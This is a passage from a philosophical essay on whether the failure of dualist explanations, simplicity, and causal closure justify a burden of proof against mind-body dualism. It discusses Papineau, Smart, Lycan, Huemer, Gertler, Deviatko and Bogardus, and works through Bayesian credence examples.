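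If Papineau is right, the gap is poor evidence against physicalism. But a physicalist who accepts his account must give up part of the inductive argument. She can't predict that neuroscientists will one day make the link between brain and experience as clear as the link between chemistry and digestion, because on his account it may never feel that clear. She can still predict that they will find brain processes that always accompany particular experiences and share their causes and effects. Many dualists predict the same correlations, although they disagree with her about whether experiences have effects.

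So both sides can explain why their failures were to be expected. Papineau's explanation rests on the claim that people are natural dualists, which psychologists could investigate separately. Chalmers's rests on the fact that nobody can observe another person's experiences. Neither explanation seems to have been invented just to excuse the failures, and I see no general reason to set *r* much lower than *s*.

 

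Physicalists have their best case in partial progress, because an attempt can fail to close the gap and still explain something. Researchers have learnt a great deal about attention, sleep and colour vision, and dualists have nothing comparable of their own. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* suggests that once scientists have distinguished the components of consciousness, people may ask "What is consciousness?" less often, as biologists now rarely ask "What is life?". It adds that success is not certain.

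Dennett and Chalmers disagree, however, about whether any of this is progress towards explaining experience. Dennett thinks that each function scientists explain leaves less to wonder about, while Chalmers thinks they could explain every function and still have the hard problem. As with neural dependence, the success so far counts against dualists who expected a non-physical mind to perform some of these functions, but hardly against property dualists. Even if people stop asking about consciousness, that won't show that anyone has answered the question, because they may have grown tired of it.

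### Giving up the work without giving up the belief

A failed explanation may be only weak evidence against the view behind it. Roux thought that development was a physical process, and he tried to explain it by supposing that each cell receives only part of the hereditary material. Driesch's sea urchin experiments were strong evidence against that explanation, but biologists still think Roux was right that development is physical.

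A whole research programme, a series of attempts that share a method, can also fail even though the view behind it is true. Anyone who tried to learn what stars are made of by collecting samples would have failed, even though they were right that stars are made of something. A programme's failure is more damaging to the view if the method should have worked had the view been true, or if a rival programme has succeeded at the same task. Both were true of Liebig's vital force. Naturalistic dualists haven't yet found the laws they are looking for, but it isn't clear that they should have by now, and their rivals haven't closed the explanatory gap.

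A person can have good reason to stop working on dualism long before she has good reason to disbelieve it. Suppose her credence in dualism is 30 per cent, divided equally between two versions. On the first, each attempt to find a psychophysical law has a 5 per cent chance of success. On the second, the laws are much harder to find and the chance is 0.1 per cent. After twenty failures, her credence in dualism has fallen by about a quarter, to 22 per cent. Her probability that the next attempt will succeed has fallen by nearly three-fifths, from about 0.8 per cent to 0.3 per cent, because most of her remaining credence in dualism is in the second version.

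Whether she should carry on depends on how valuable a success would be, what the attempt would require and what else she could do with her time. A chance of 0.3 per cent might justify a few months of a philosopher's work but not a large laboratory. These considerations are not evidence for or against dualism. Dennett's verdict in 1996 was also a practical one. He wrote that Chalmers's proposal could go "on the back burner" until Chalmers offered independent grounds for making experience basic. He thought the proposal was in a worse position than vitalism, because vitalists at least wanted to explain reproduction, metabolism and self-repair.

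Physicalists can face the same choice. Someone who agrees with McGinn that human beings may be unable to solve the problem could stop looking for a physical explanation of experience and remain a physicalist. Chalmers thinks it is premature to give up, and that researchers should try a different method of explanation when one fails. This is sensible advice if there is another method to try, and it applies equally to dualists who have run out of ideas for laws and physicalists who have run out of ideas for mechanisms.

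If a few researchers keep looking for dualist explanations, the rest can reasonably turn to other work and wait for results. But once everyone stops looking, the lack of further results is no longer evidence against dualism. A philosopher who says in fifty years that dualists have still explained nothing will need to check whether anyone was trying to.

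## Simplicity and physical causes as reasons against dualism

The record of failed explanations justifies only a modest loss of confidence in dualism, so a physicalist who starts with a very low credence in it needs another reason for that credence. She can argue that dualists believe in more than they need to, and that physical causes already account for everything the body does, leaving none of it for a non-physical experience to cause.

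### Smart's appeal to simplicity

Smart's main reason for identifying sensations with brain processes was Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more than we need. He thought that scientists would one day explain everything about human beings physically, with sensations as the only possible exception, and he found such an exception unbelievable. It doesn't help to say that sensations correlate with brain processes, because a thing can't correlate with itself, so this already treats them as two things, like footprints and burglars. If sensations were something extra, they would be "nomological danglers", connected to the physical world by special laws but with no effects in it.

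Lycan reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Every type of mental state goes with a type of brain state.
2. When one thing always accompanies another and we can find nothing to distinguish them, the best explanation, because it is the simplest, is that they are the same thing.
3. So mental states are probably brain states.

Smart compared dualists to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the Earth about 4000 BC with eroded cliffs and fossils already in place. No evidence could refute Gosse, but no scientist would take his hypothesis seriously, because it leaves millions of facts unexplained. A palaeontologist can explain the shape of a pterodactyl's bones by describing how pterodactyls evolved, whereas Gosse had to accept that the bones were there from the start. Smart thought dualists likewise have to accept their psychophysical laws without explanation.

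This comparison makes the identity theory seem to explain more than it does. The palaeontologist explains the bones, but someone who says that pain is brain state N doesn't explain why N is pain and not a tickle. She says that there is nothing to explain, and she may be right, but Gosse's opponents never had to say that about the bones. Smart himself seems to have had doubts. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, notes that by 1984 Smart had changed his mind about his appeal to simplicity.

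Lycan agrees that simplicity is a reason to believe a theory, but he thinks it only breaks ties between theories that are nearly equal in every other respect. Dualists have pointed out many features that seem to distinguish experiences from brain processes. Until physicalists have shown that these differences are not real, simplicity is not a reason to prefer their theory.

Smart tried to show this for several of the differences. For example, someone may have an orange after-image although a surgeon would find nothing orange in her brain. Smart answered that the brain process is the experience of having the after-image, and that this experience isn't orange. When she reports it, she means something like "what is going on in me is like what goes on when I really see an orange". Her report leaves open whether the process is physical, just as "someone is in the room" leaves open whether that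 person is the doctor. This account of her report works only if people can tell that two experiences are alike without being able to say how, and Smart wasn't sure that they can.

Lycan's other objection is that the correlations never appeared. He thinks neuroscientists could never describe what everyone who believes that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square has in common, since there are no "Frenchman" neurons. However, he admits in a footnote that Smart never expected such correlations for beliefs. Smart's argument was about sensations, for which correlations are more plausible, at least within one species. Churchland's predictions about impossible colours depend on such a correlation.

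The objection is a bigger problem for physicalists who want to apply the argument to the whole mind. Most of them now accept that different physical states can underlie the same mental state, so that an android could think about the square root of two without a brain like ours. They can't argue that each mental state is identical to the one type of brain state that always accompanies it, because they don't think such a type exists.

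### Whether simpler theories are more likely to be true

Gertler suspects that people feel dualists have the heavier burden of proof because of simplicity. If physicalists are right, a complete theory of the world might need fewer basic kinds of thing and fewer basic laws. Some physicalists go further and say that simplicity matters so much that we should distrust the intuitions about Mary and zombies that would make us give it up.

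Gertler replies that simplicity helps us choose between theories only when they fit the data equally well, and the knowledge argument and the zombie argument are meant to show that physicalism can't fit all the data. We would need a good reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true before we could distrust those arguments for the sake of simplicity.

An obvious reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true is that scientists prefer them and have been very successful. But Gertler, following Huemer, points out that this is circular, because we infer that successful theories are true on the grounds that their truth is the simplest explanation of their success. She also cites Elliott Sober, who argued in 2009 that preferring simpler theories may lead to better predictions even if they are no more likely to be true. *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical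 Theory-Choice* (Lange 2022) quotes a later book in which Sober says that he often raises an eyebrow when philosophers appeal to simplicity in ways that "float free" from the scientific uses he understands.

Huemer uses everyday cases to explain why simplicity sometimes favors a hypothesis. Suppose a woman's lamp and computer go off at the same moment. She should suspect a power cut rather than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash, because a power cut would turn both off together, while two separate failures could have happened at any two times. Suppose instead that she leaves both on, goes to Hawaii for six months, and finds them off when she returns. A power cut is still the simpler explanation but no longer the better one, because it would have to have started shortly before she got home. Huemer concludes that the simpler hypothesis was better in the first case because it made the evidence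 more probable, not because simplicity mattered for its own sake.

He then asks whether physicalists have this kind of advantage over dualists. A dualist can adjust her psychophysical laws to fit whatever correlations neuroscientists find, and a physicalist can just as easily adjust her claims about which brain states are which experiences. If pain had been correlated with some brain state other than N, neither would have had to give up her view.

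Huemer also considers two reasons for thinking a simpler theory more probable before any evidence comes in. One is that there is a simplest possible theory but no most complex one. The probabilities of infinitely many theories can add up to 1 only if they eventually shrink, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This argument may help an astronomer decide how many unseen planets to posit. But Huemer sees physicalism and dualism as two of four main answers to the question of how mind and matter are related, rather than as the first two steps in an endless series. The others are idealism, on which everything is mental, and neutral monism, on which mind and matter both come from something that is neither.

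The other reason is that complex theories usually outnumber simple ones, so each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability. On Huemer's list, however, three views have one basic kind of state and only one, dualism, has two. That count would favour dualism, though Huemer thinks this way of dividing up the theories is too arbitrary to show anything.

A physicalist believes that the physical facts are enough to guarantee the pain, and a dualist denies this. Her view is therefore not physicalism with something added, so it doesn't have to be less probable on that account. Someone who accepts the physical facts and has no opinion about how pain is related to them believes less than either.

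Bradley (2017) gives the best answer on behalf of physicalists in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*. Bradley accepts Huemer's account of why simplicity matters but thinks that Huemer considered the wrong evidence. The relevant evidence is that pain goes with some type of brain state, and it makes no difference to either side which one. The two have to go together if pain is identical to a type of brain state, whereas if dualism is true, pains could have come and gone whatever the brain was doing. Similarly, if everything is physical, all physical effects must have physical causes, but if dualism is true, some of them might not.

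Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.5 to physicalism, 0.25 to interactionism and 0.25 to epiphenomenalism. She then learns that every physical effect has a physical cause that leaves no room for any other. This rules out interactionism, so her credence in physicalism rises to 0.67 and her credence in dualism falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Bradley is right that the evidence favours physicalism over dualism as a whole. But her credence in epiphenomenalism also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, and she still thinks physicalism twice as probable as epiphenomenalism.

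Bradley accepts this, and it is a serious problem for Smart. The dualists Smart argued against were epiphenomenalists, and he said no conceivable experiment could decide between their view and his. If so, nothing we could observe would give him the kind of advantage Bradley describes. The correlations don't give him that advantage either, because a dualist who believes in psychophysical laws expects pain to go with some brain state as confidently as Smart did.

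Physicalists could still say that simplicity is some reason to prefer their view even when the evidence is the same on both sides. Lange thinks Huemer and Sober are too pessimistic about simplicity, but his main examples are about how to understand a practice, such as what makes something a scientific explanation, and not about what exists. He suggests only that simplicity will probably turn out to matter to questions about what exists too. This might justify a slight preference for physicalism, but it is a poor reason to start with a credence of 0.1 in dualism.

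### The causal argument

David Papineau's argument of 2002 seems to avoid these problems, because it starts from what experiences do:

1. Some conscious experiences have physical effects.
2. All physical effects have sufficient physical causes.
3. The physical effects of experiences aren't always overdetermined, which means that they don't always have two distinct causes, each sufficient for them.
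4. So the experiences that have physical effects are identical to some of the physical causes of those effects.

Suppose someone stubs his toe and winces. By premise 1, his pain makes him wince. By premise 2, something physical, presumably activity in his nerve cells, is enough to make him wince. By premise 3, these aren't two separate causes. So his pain must be part of the physical activity.

The argument is valid, so a dualist has to reject a premise. Interactionists reject causal closure, the claim that all physical effects have sufficient physical causes. Epiphenomenalists deny that experiences have physical effects. A few dualists accept both claims and say that overdetermination happens all the time.

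### Whether a mind could move a body

Critics attacked interactionism long before anyone had good evidence for causal closure. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could move a body. He compared it to the way gravity moves a stone, but she was not persuaded.

Lycan thinks the interaction problem is by far the most damaging objection to substance dualism. Dualists still have no good model of how a mind moves a body, though nobody ever believed it does so as one billiard ball moves another. Lycan doesn't think this is fatal, because philosophers have no good theory of causation in general. According to David Lewis, for example, one event causes another if, roughly, the second would not have happened without the first. If he is right, a non-physical decision could easily cause an arm to rise.

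Lycan also suggests that dualists stop saying that minds are nowhere and instead place them where they feel as if they are, in the head behind the eyes. Two physical things can't be in the same place, but an immaterial mind isn't physical, and heads are mostly empty space anyway. Isaac Newton also thought that minds have locations. Elisabeth told Descartes that she would find it easier to believe that the soul is extended than that something immaterial could move a body.

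Giving minds a location also helps with the pairing problem. Suppose two minds have exactly the same thoughts at the same times. If neither has a location, it is hard to say why one moves Smith's arm and the other moves Jones's. If one is in Smith's head and the other is in Jones's, their locations explain the difference.

Lycan points out that epiphenomenalism doesn't solve the interaction problem, because epiphenomenalists still think that brains cause experiences. The causal argument is a different objection. Papineau doubts that Descartes's successors worried much about how things as different as mind and matter could interact. He objects instead that scientists now know a lot about what moves matter, and they haven't found non-physical minds among the causes.

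### Energy conservation

Another objection, which goes back to Leibniz, is that a non-physical mind would have to add energy to the body or take energy away from it, which would violate the conservation of energy. Lycan cites a 1981 reply by Edward Averill and Bernard Keating, who distinguished weaker and stronger versions of the conservation laws. Roughly, on a weak version, the total energy of a system stays the same as long as nothing outside the system acts on it. A strong version adds that nothing non-physical can make a difference. Physicists need only the weak version, which allows a mind to act on a brain from outside the physical system. Philosophers who use the strong version against dualists assume what they want to prove.

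More recent work goes deeper into the physics. Physicists derive the conservation of energy from a symmetry, which is that the laws governing a system are the same at all times. For a particle with mass *m*, velocity *v* and potential energy *V*, the total energy is

E = ½mv² + V.

If *V* depends only on where the particle is, any kinetic energy the particle gains equals the potential energy it loses, so *E* is constant. But if *V* at a given place can also change over time, *E* changes at the rate

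dE/dt = ∂V/∂t.

Suppose that when someone decides to raise her arm, her mind alters the forces on particles in her brain. The forces at those places then vary over time, so there is no reason to expect the particles' energy to stay constant. Pitts, in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), concludes that the traditional objection from energy conservation fails because interactionists already deny the symmetry from which physicists derive the conservation law. Pitts adds that this point is hardly new to philosophers of physics.

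Pitts also criticizes dualists who try to show that minds can move bodies without changing the total energy. Noether's theorem connects symmetries with conservation laws, and the connection holds in both directions. If energy is conserved, the corresponding symmetry holds, so interactionists who say that minds break the symmetry can't also say that energy is conserved. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (2019), Cucu and Pitts advise them to accept that energy isn't conserved in the parts of the brain where the mind acts. Because conservation laws apply separately to each place, energy could still be conserved everywhere else.

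Physics still poses a threat to interactionism. Pitts argues that general relativity makes interactionism harder to defend, because in the simplest models its equations force any nonphysical influence to be zero, although more complicated models may leave some room for it. But the ordinary law of energy conservation can't establish causal closure. Cucu and Pitts think a good objection to interactionism would have to come from studying the brain.

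### The evidence for causal closure

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), Papineau agrees that the crucial evidence came from physiology, and he describes the history. In the early seventeenth century, many scientists thought that a body changes its motion only when another body hits it. Leibniz saw that this left Descartes's soul with no way to move the body. Newton's physics removed this obstacle by allowing forces that act without contact. The conservation of energy, which physicists adopted in the mid-nineteenth century, still allowed mental forces, provided they obeyed strict laws that kept them from creating energy from nothing. Many people thought that the mind stores up energy and releases it in action, which is where the phrase "nervous energy" comes from.

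Twentieth-century research on nerve cells ended belief in mental forces. Physiologists found no effects in these cells that they couldn't explain with the basic physical forces that also act outside living things. In the 1950s, philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism that relied on causal closure, and Papineau uses this timing to answer the charge that physicalism is just a fashion or an article of faith.

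This is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Huemer points out that nobody has a complete causal explanation of everything that happens in the brain. Bradley replies that the physical world at least appears to be closed, and that this is more likely if physicalism is true. How much more likely depends on where and how often an interactionist expects the mind to act. Physiologists should have noticed by now if the mind pushes on nerve cells all the time, but experiments on single cells could easily have missed it if it acts only occasionally, in a few parts of a living and conscious brain. An interactionist can avoid the evidence by saying that the mind acts this rarely, but that makes her view harder to test, and she needs some reason other than convenience to believe it.

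Some interactionists hope that quantum mechanics allows the mind to affect the brain, since physical causes may settle only the chances of an event. John Eccles suggested that the mind could determine which of the possible events happens in the brain. Papineau replies that closure then applies to the chances. If physical causes have already fixed a 50 per cent chance that a nerve cell will fire, a mind that makes a difference must change that chance. Bradley cites a similar objection from Chalmers, that these events are supposed to be completely random.

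A subtler problem is that the principle "all physical effects have sufficient physical causes" may be too weak to rule out dualism. Suppose that N causes a non-physical pain, and the pain then causes the wince. N is still a sufficient physical cause of the wince, because it causes the wince through the pain. So an interactionist could accept the principle. Lowe argues in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* that some forms of dualism are compatible with even the strongest plausible closure principles. To rule out this case, a physicalist has to claim that every step between N and the wince is physical. Research on nerve cells supports this stronger claim, but only as far as physiologists have traced the steps.

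Gertler objects that closure depends on how we describe the effects. Physicists describe things by their structure and dynamics, meaning how they are arranged and how they change and interact. If we describe a wince in this way, as certain muscles moving at a certain speed, we can more or less count on an explanation of the same kind. But the wince might also have features that such a description leaves out. A physical explanation would not cover those features, so experiences could help to explain them without being redundant. Physicalists have to assume there are no such features, and Gertler argues that no experiment could show this.

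She is right that this is an assumption, but a dualist gains little by rejecting it. When people say that pain makes them wince, they mean that it makes their muscles move, and physicists can describe that movement. If the pain explains only some hidden feature of the wince, it doesn't explain why the face moves.

### Experiences with no effects

An epiphenomenalist can accept all the physiology, but she has to say that nobody ever winced because of a pain or laughed because of a tickle. On her view, the brain states that cause the pain and the tickle also cause the wince and the laugh.

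Many philosophers think this makes her position self-defeating. If experiences have no effects, her own experiences did not help cause her to believe in them or write about them. David Armstrong argued more generally that we could never have a good reason to believe in something that has no effects. Lycan answers that people know some things about the future, although future events haven't caused their beliefs. An epiphenomenalist can add that N causes both her pain and her belief that she is in pain, so the belief is reliable even though the pain doesn't cause it.

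This reply is better than it first sounds, but it has an odd consequence. If the laws linking N to pain had been different and N had produced no experience, she would still have written the same books about how obvious it is that she has experiences. She can say that she is directly aware of her pain and doesn't have to infer it. But many people will still find it easier to believe that pain is a brain process than that it has no effect on what they say about it.

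Lycan reports that Papineau doesn't base his case on this oddness. Papineau concedes that only "standard principles of theory choice" count against epiphenomenalism, and he appeals to simplicity. He argues that we should prefer a view that unifies mind and brain if it fits the data as well as a view on which the brain causes experiences that have no effects. This is Smart's argument, and it has the same weakness.

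### Two causes for every wince

The remaining option is to say that pain and N each cause the wince and that either would have been enough. Gertler compares this to two alarm clocks that go off at the same time. Either alone would have woken the sleeper, and adding a second alarm doesn't stop the first from working.

A dualist can explain why N and the pain occur together, because she thinks that N causes the pain. But she needs another set of laws, under which pain makes people wince in just the cases where N would have made them wince anyway. We could never notice these laws at work, since the body would move in the same way without them.

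Lycan calls this view "silly and stupid" but says there is no evidence against it and that its only fault is a lack of simplicity. This seems right, because no experiment could separate the contribution of the pain from that of N if the two always occur together and always have the same effects. For the same reason, a dualist cannot have evidence for the second set of laws. She would be positing them only to keep the belief that pain makes people wince.

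Many physicalists think that creatures with different brains can share an experience, so they usually deny that the experience is identical to any one type of brain state. Jaegwon Kim argued that the wince then has two causes on their view too. They reply that this kind of overdetermination is harmless, because N guarantees the pain and so the pain isn't a separate addition to the world. A dualist can't say this, since she thinks N could have occurred without pain. But physicalists who give this reply can't also claim that the causal argument proves an identity.

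### How far the causal argument depends on simplicity

Lycan thinks he has seen no good argument for materialism, and that Papineau's argument ultimately rests on simplicity. Taken as a proof, it does, because Papineau uses simplicity to reject epiphenomenalism, and nothing else seems to count against universal overdetermination.

But a physicalist doesn't need a proof. She has evidence against interactionism from the physiology of nerve cells, and this evidence doesn't depend on any general preference for simple theories about the mind. She also has a reason to doubt epiphenomenalism, which is that people seem to wince and complain because of their pains. (Interactionists share this reason.)

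How strongly these reasons together count against dualism depends on how probable someone found each kind of dualism beforehand. The person who gave 0.25 each to interactionism and epiphenomenalism ended up with a credence of 0.33 in dualism. Suppose instead that she had found epiphenomenalism hard to believe and had given it 0.05, with 0.45 for interactionism and 0.5 for physicalism. If she became certain of closure, her credence in dualism would fall to 0.09. If she thought the physiological evidence was only five times as probable under physicalism or epiphenomenalism as under interactionism, it would fall to 0.22.

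Physicalists can therefore use the causal argument to meet a burden of proof against interactionists without appealing to simplicity. The argument has much less force against someone who is convinced by the zombie argument and already accepts that her experiences may have no effects. She and the physicalist agree about every movement the body makes, so the physicalist has to show either that the zombie argument fails or that an experience without effects is too strange to believe in.

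The physiology of nerve cells is also part of the record of failed non-physical explanations. A physicalist who has already lowered her credence in dualism because of this evidence can't count it again when she reaches premise 2.

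## Whether dualists and physicalists are held to the same standard

A physicalist who counts the same evidence twice makes a mistake in her own favour, probably without noticing. Lycan noticed something similar in himself, and admits in *Giving Dualism its Due* that he does not "proportion [his] belief to the evidence". He used to think the arguments favoured materialism, and now thinks the arguments on both sides fail. He is still a materialist, and says he has no sympathy with any dualist view "and never will".

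He also describes the standard he had applied. He felt entitled to "thumb my nose at dualism" until someone gave him a valid argument for it in which he had to accept every premise. Hardly any philosophical argument is that good. One argument for materialism, which David Lewis and David Armstrong put forward independently in the 1960s, runs roughly as follows:

1. Pain is whatever state has a certain role: bodily damage typically causes it, and it typically causes wincing, crying out and so on.
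2. The state with that role is the firing of certain nerve fibres.
3. So pain is the firing of those fibres.

The argument is valid, but Lycan points out that a dualist can reject both premises. She can say that pain is primarily what feels like pain, and that people have to discover its causes and effects. She can also say that two states play the causal role, one physical and one nonphysical. By Lycan's old standard, she could then dismiss materialism.

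Lycan suspects that all philosophers demand more of their opponents than of themselves. Even if he is right, that isn't evidence for dualism, because people can reach the right answer by an unfair method. But it would limit how much we can learn from the fact that the majority favors physicalism. Someone who rejects every argument short of a proof will reject good arguments along with bad ones, so we can't infer much from her rejection about whether the arguments were good.

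### Extraordinary claims

In *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, Deviatko (2025) argues that analytic philosophers often expect more of arguments for dualism than of arguments for physicalism. The usual justification is the maxim, popularized by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Deviatko traces the maxim to David Hume, who wrote that the more unusual an event is, the less a witness's report of it should persuade us.

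Deviatko accepts the maxim and agrees that dualism is extraordinary. He thinks the natural sciences have been so successful that we should hesitate to posit anything they can't study, and no physical instrument could detect an experience that only one person can access. This makes dualism hard to test, but it makes dualism improbable only if we already expect everything real to be detectable by some physical instrument.

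Deviatko sees this difficulty and distinguishes physicalism from naturalism, the weaker view that nothing supernatural exists. He thinks the success of science supports only naturalism. Historians find the causes of events without reducing anything to physics, and physicists have had to add new basic things before, as they did with electromagnetism. A dualist can therefore be a naturalist. Deviatko concludes that asking more of dualists isn't necessarily a mistake, but that people who do so rely on metaphysical assumptions they should defend. He also allows standards to vary with the consequences of error, although it isn't clear what consequences a mistake about dualism would have for anyone.

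Deviatko's test case is the knowledge argument, which he regards as the kind of extraordinary evidence the maxim requires. Dennett replied by changing the end of the story so that the first coloured thing Mary sees is a bright blue banana. He thinks she would spot the trick, because someone who knew every physical fact about colour vision could work out what seeing yellow would be like. Deviatko objects that Dennett assumes this without showing it.

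That is true, but Jackson doesn't show that Mary would learn something either. He tells a story and relies on his readers to find the ending obvious, as Dennett does. Deviatko grants that intuition plays a large part in Jackson's version, yet he calls it a demonstration and Dennett's a presumption. Deviatko seems more lenient with the side he thinks others treat harshly.

His better example is the argument that Jackson used against himself after he became a materialist. Deviatko takes it from a reconstruction by Howard Robinson, a dualist:

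1. If the knowledge argument is sound and the physical world is causally closed, the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects.
2. It is not credible that they have no physical effects.
3. So either the knowledge argument is unsound or the physical world is not causally closed.
4. The success of science obliges us to believe that the physical world is causally closed.
5. So the knowledge argument is unsound.

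Robinson complains that this doesn't tell us where the knowledge argument goes wrong. But we can sometimes reject an argument without finding the error. *Undefeated dualism* (Bogardus 2012) gives the example of a well-known "proof" that 2 = 1. Let a = b, where neither is zero. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², so (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. The error is dividing by a − b, which is zero, but someone who missed it should still reject the proof.

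Jackson can reason like this only if he is confident enough of his premises. Leaving overdetermination aside, at most two of these three claims can be true: the knowledge argument is sound, the physical world is causally closed, and experiences have physical effects. Anyone's credences in them should therefore add up to no more than 2. Someone who considers each claim separately and gives it 0.9 has a total of 2.7, so she has to lower her credences by at least 0.7 in total. Jackson in effect took it all from the knowledge argument, while an interactionist would take it from closure and an epiphenomenalist from the claim that experiences have effects.

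Deviatko thinks Jackson had an easier task the second time, because he could assume closure without arguing for it. Deviatko concedes that physicalists may have independent grounds for closure and needn't repeat them in every paper. This seems right. The physiology of nerve cells is a reason to take more of the 0.7 from the knowledge argument than from closure, but it doesn't justify taking none of it from closure.

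### Reasoning from the armchair

A physicalist might answer that closure at least has some support from observation, whereas dualists have only thought experiments. Gertler argues that this contrast is misleading, because physicalists claim that N could not occur without pain. Observation can show that something is possible, as when we see a cat on a mat, but it can't show that something is impossible. Even if every creature with N were in pain, the reason might be a law of nature that could have been different, which is what dualists believe.

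She illustrates this with a séance. If lighting candles and reciting certain words always made a ghost appear, a reliable law would connect something physical with the ghost, but that wouldn't make the ghost physical.

Physicalists can reply that chemists never had to observe a necessity either. They found evidence that water is H2O, and if water is H2O, it couldn't have been anything else, because nothing can be distinct from itself. In the same way, an identity theorist needs evidence only that pain is N. This is a good reply, but observation can show only that N always accompanies pain. To conclude that N is pain, the identity theorist needs a principle such as simplicity, which nobody can test in a laboratory. The same is true of the principle dualists need. According to Gertler, they assume that if the physical facts necessitated experience, we would be able to see why.

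Some physicalists say that nobody can really imagine knowing every physical fact about colour vision, so nobody can judge what Mary would learn. Gertler answers that if we know so little about the brain and fundamental physics, we should also be less confident that a complete theory of the world will be physical.

Meixner (2005), in *Physicalism, Dualism, and Intellectual Honesty*, concludes that dualism is "rationally at least on a par with physicalism". He argues that neuroscientists could at best learn which physical conditions are necessary and sufficient for each mental event. Any further claim, including the claim that the mental event is itself physical, is metaphysics. He thinks causal closure is also a metaphysical claim, because physicists could continue to look for the physical causes of physical events even if a few events in brains turned out to have nonphysical causes.

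Even if Meixner is right about all of this, the two views may not be equally probable. "The sun will rise tomorrow" and "the sun has risen for the last time" both go beyond what we have observed, but the first is far more probable. To establish parity, he has to compare the reasons for each view, and his comparison depends partly on how he defines physicalism. He counts as physicalists only those who think that everything mental is identical with something physical. On his definition, someone who thinks that physical facts guarantee pain, but that pain isn't identical with any of them, doesn't oppose dualism.

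He defends this definition with an example from geometry. The lengths of a triangle's sides fix its angles, but having certain angles is a different property from having sides of certain lengths. Most physicalists would accept this comparison. If God had drawn the three sides, he would not have needed to add the angles, and they think that if he had created N, he would not have needed to add pain.

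### Turning the burden round

Meixner also says that the burden of proof is on physicalists, since experiences don't appear to be brain events. Bogardus gives the fullest version of this argument:

1. When we consider certain thought experiments, it seems true that pain is not a brain state.
2. If something seems true, we ought to believe it unless we have a reason that defeats this appearance.
3. We have no such reason.
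4. So we ought to be dualists.

To support premise 1, Bogardus asks us to imagine being in severe pain while watching our own brain in perfect detail on a scanner. We attend to the pain and call it "this", then pick any brain state and call it "that". Bogardus finds it obvious that this is not that, and he quotes physicalists who also feel drawn to this view. Papineau writes of a "compelling intuition" that the mind is distinct from the material world, and Dennett concedes that his experiences seem as if they "cannot be brain happenings".

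Bogardus defends premise 2 by pointing to what philosophers do elsewhere. Many once defined knowledge as justified true belief. They gave up this definition because of cases by Edmund Gettier, in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Such a person doesn't seem to have knowledge, and most philosophers consider that enough to reject the definition.

Premise 3 covers two kinds of reason. One is a *rebutting* defeater, an argument that dualism is false. Bogardus doubts that any such argument could succeed by itself, because the uncertainty of its premises adds up. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of four independent premises should be only 66 per cent sure that all four are true. That isn't enough to overturn a belief she is 90 per cent sure of. But a confident physicalist can say the same about the knowledge argument and the zombie argument. This is close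 to the standard Lycan confessed to, and anyone who adopts it can keep more or less whatever view she started with.

An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to distrust the appearance itself. A physicalist has one if she can explain why dualism would seem true even if it were false.

### Why dualism seems true

Papineau's explanation starts from the different ways people can think about an experience. Imagining a pain produces a faint copy of it. Thinking about nerve fibres doesn't, so people feel that this second thought leaves out the pain, and they conclude that nerve fibres and pain are different things. This is a fallacy, because a thought can be about pain without hurting.

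Bogardus objects that a missing feeling isn't enough to make two things seem different. Suppose he overhears friends discussing Smith's favourite colour, doesn't learn which colour it is, and names it Kevin. Thinking of red gives him a faint image of red, and thinking of Kevin doesn't, but he isn't inclined to deny that Kevin is red. The objection is fair, and Papineau needs to add something, perhaps that people already have a definite picture of what brain tissue is like.

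Bogardus also discusses a 2011 psychological proposal by Fiala, Arico and Nichols. They think people have a quick, automatic process for recognising minds, which responds to things such as eyes and self-propelled movement. Brain tissue has neither, so the process doesn't respond when people think about it, and they lack the usual gut feeling that something conscious is there. Bogardus replies that the process doesn't respond to a crooked floorboard either. If its failure to respond were a reason to distrust the intuition that pain isn't a brain state, it would also be a reason to distrust the intuition that pain isn't a crooked floorboard.

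This reply overlooks the other evidence about floorboards. People are often in pain when there are no crooked floorboards nearby, so someone who ignored her intuition would still have good reason to deny that the two are identical. If N always accompanies pain, she has no such evidence about N, and her intuition is her only reason to deny that N is pain. Explaining the intuition can therefore undermine her belief about the brain without weakening her belief about floorboards.

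Chalmers's *meta-problem* of consciousness is the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. He thinks solving it would probably help with the hard problem itself. He has also considered an argument that our beliefs about consciousness are unjustified if they can be correctly explained without mentioning consciousness. He rejects the conclusion, and most physicalists would too, because it would undermine the belief that anyone is ever in pain. Physicalists need only say that pain seems non-physical for reasons that have nothing to do with its being non-physical.

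People disagree about what those reasons are. One suggestion is that we have no conceptual link between brain states and experiences, and that we mistake this for a real difference. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, calls this highly implausible as an account of the intuitions. An example from Bogardus supports him. Chomolungma is another name for Mount Everest. If you know only that something has that name, you have no conceptual link between Chomolungma and Everest, but you don't feel that they must be different. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the meta-problem will help. He argues that each of the main views about the hard problem can explain why people report a hard problem, and that we have no way to decide which explanation is correct.

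Bogardus is right that it isn't enough to mention a possible source of error, but a serious possibility does count. Suppose someone gives dualism a credence of 0.1 before she considers how it seems. She thinks dualism would have a 95 per cent chance of seeming true if it were true. If physicalism is true, she thinks dualism would have a 90 per cent chance of seeming true if something like Papineau's explanation is right, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. She then finds that dualism does seem true. If she had ruled out Papineau's explanation, her credence in dualism would rise to 0.26. If she had been certain that, given physicalism, such an explanation is right, her credence would stay at about 0.1. If she had thought this as likely as not, which is roughly where White's argument leaves her, it would rise to 0.15. In that last case, the fact that dualism seems true is some evidence for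 it, but much less than Bogardus needs.

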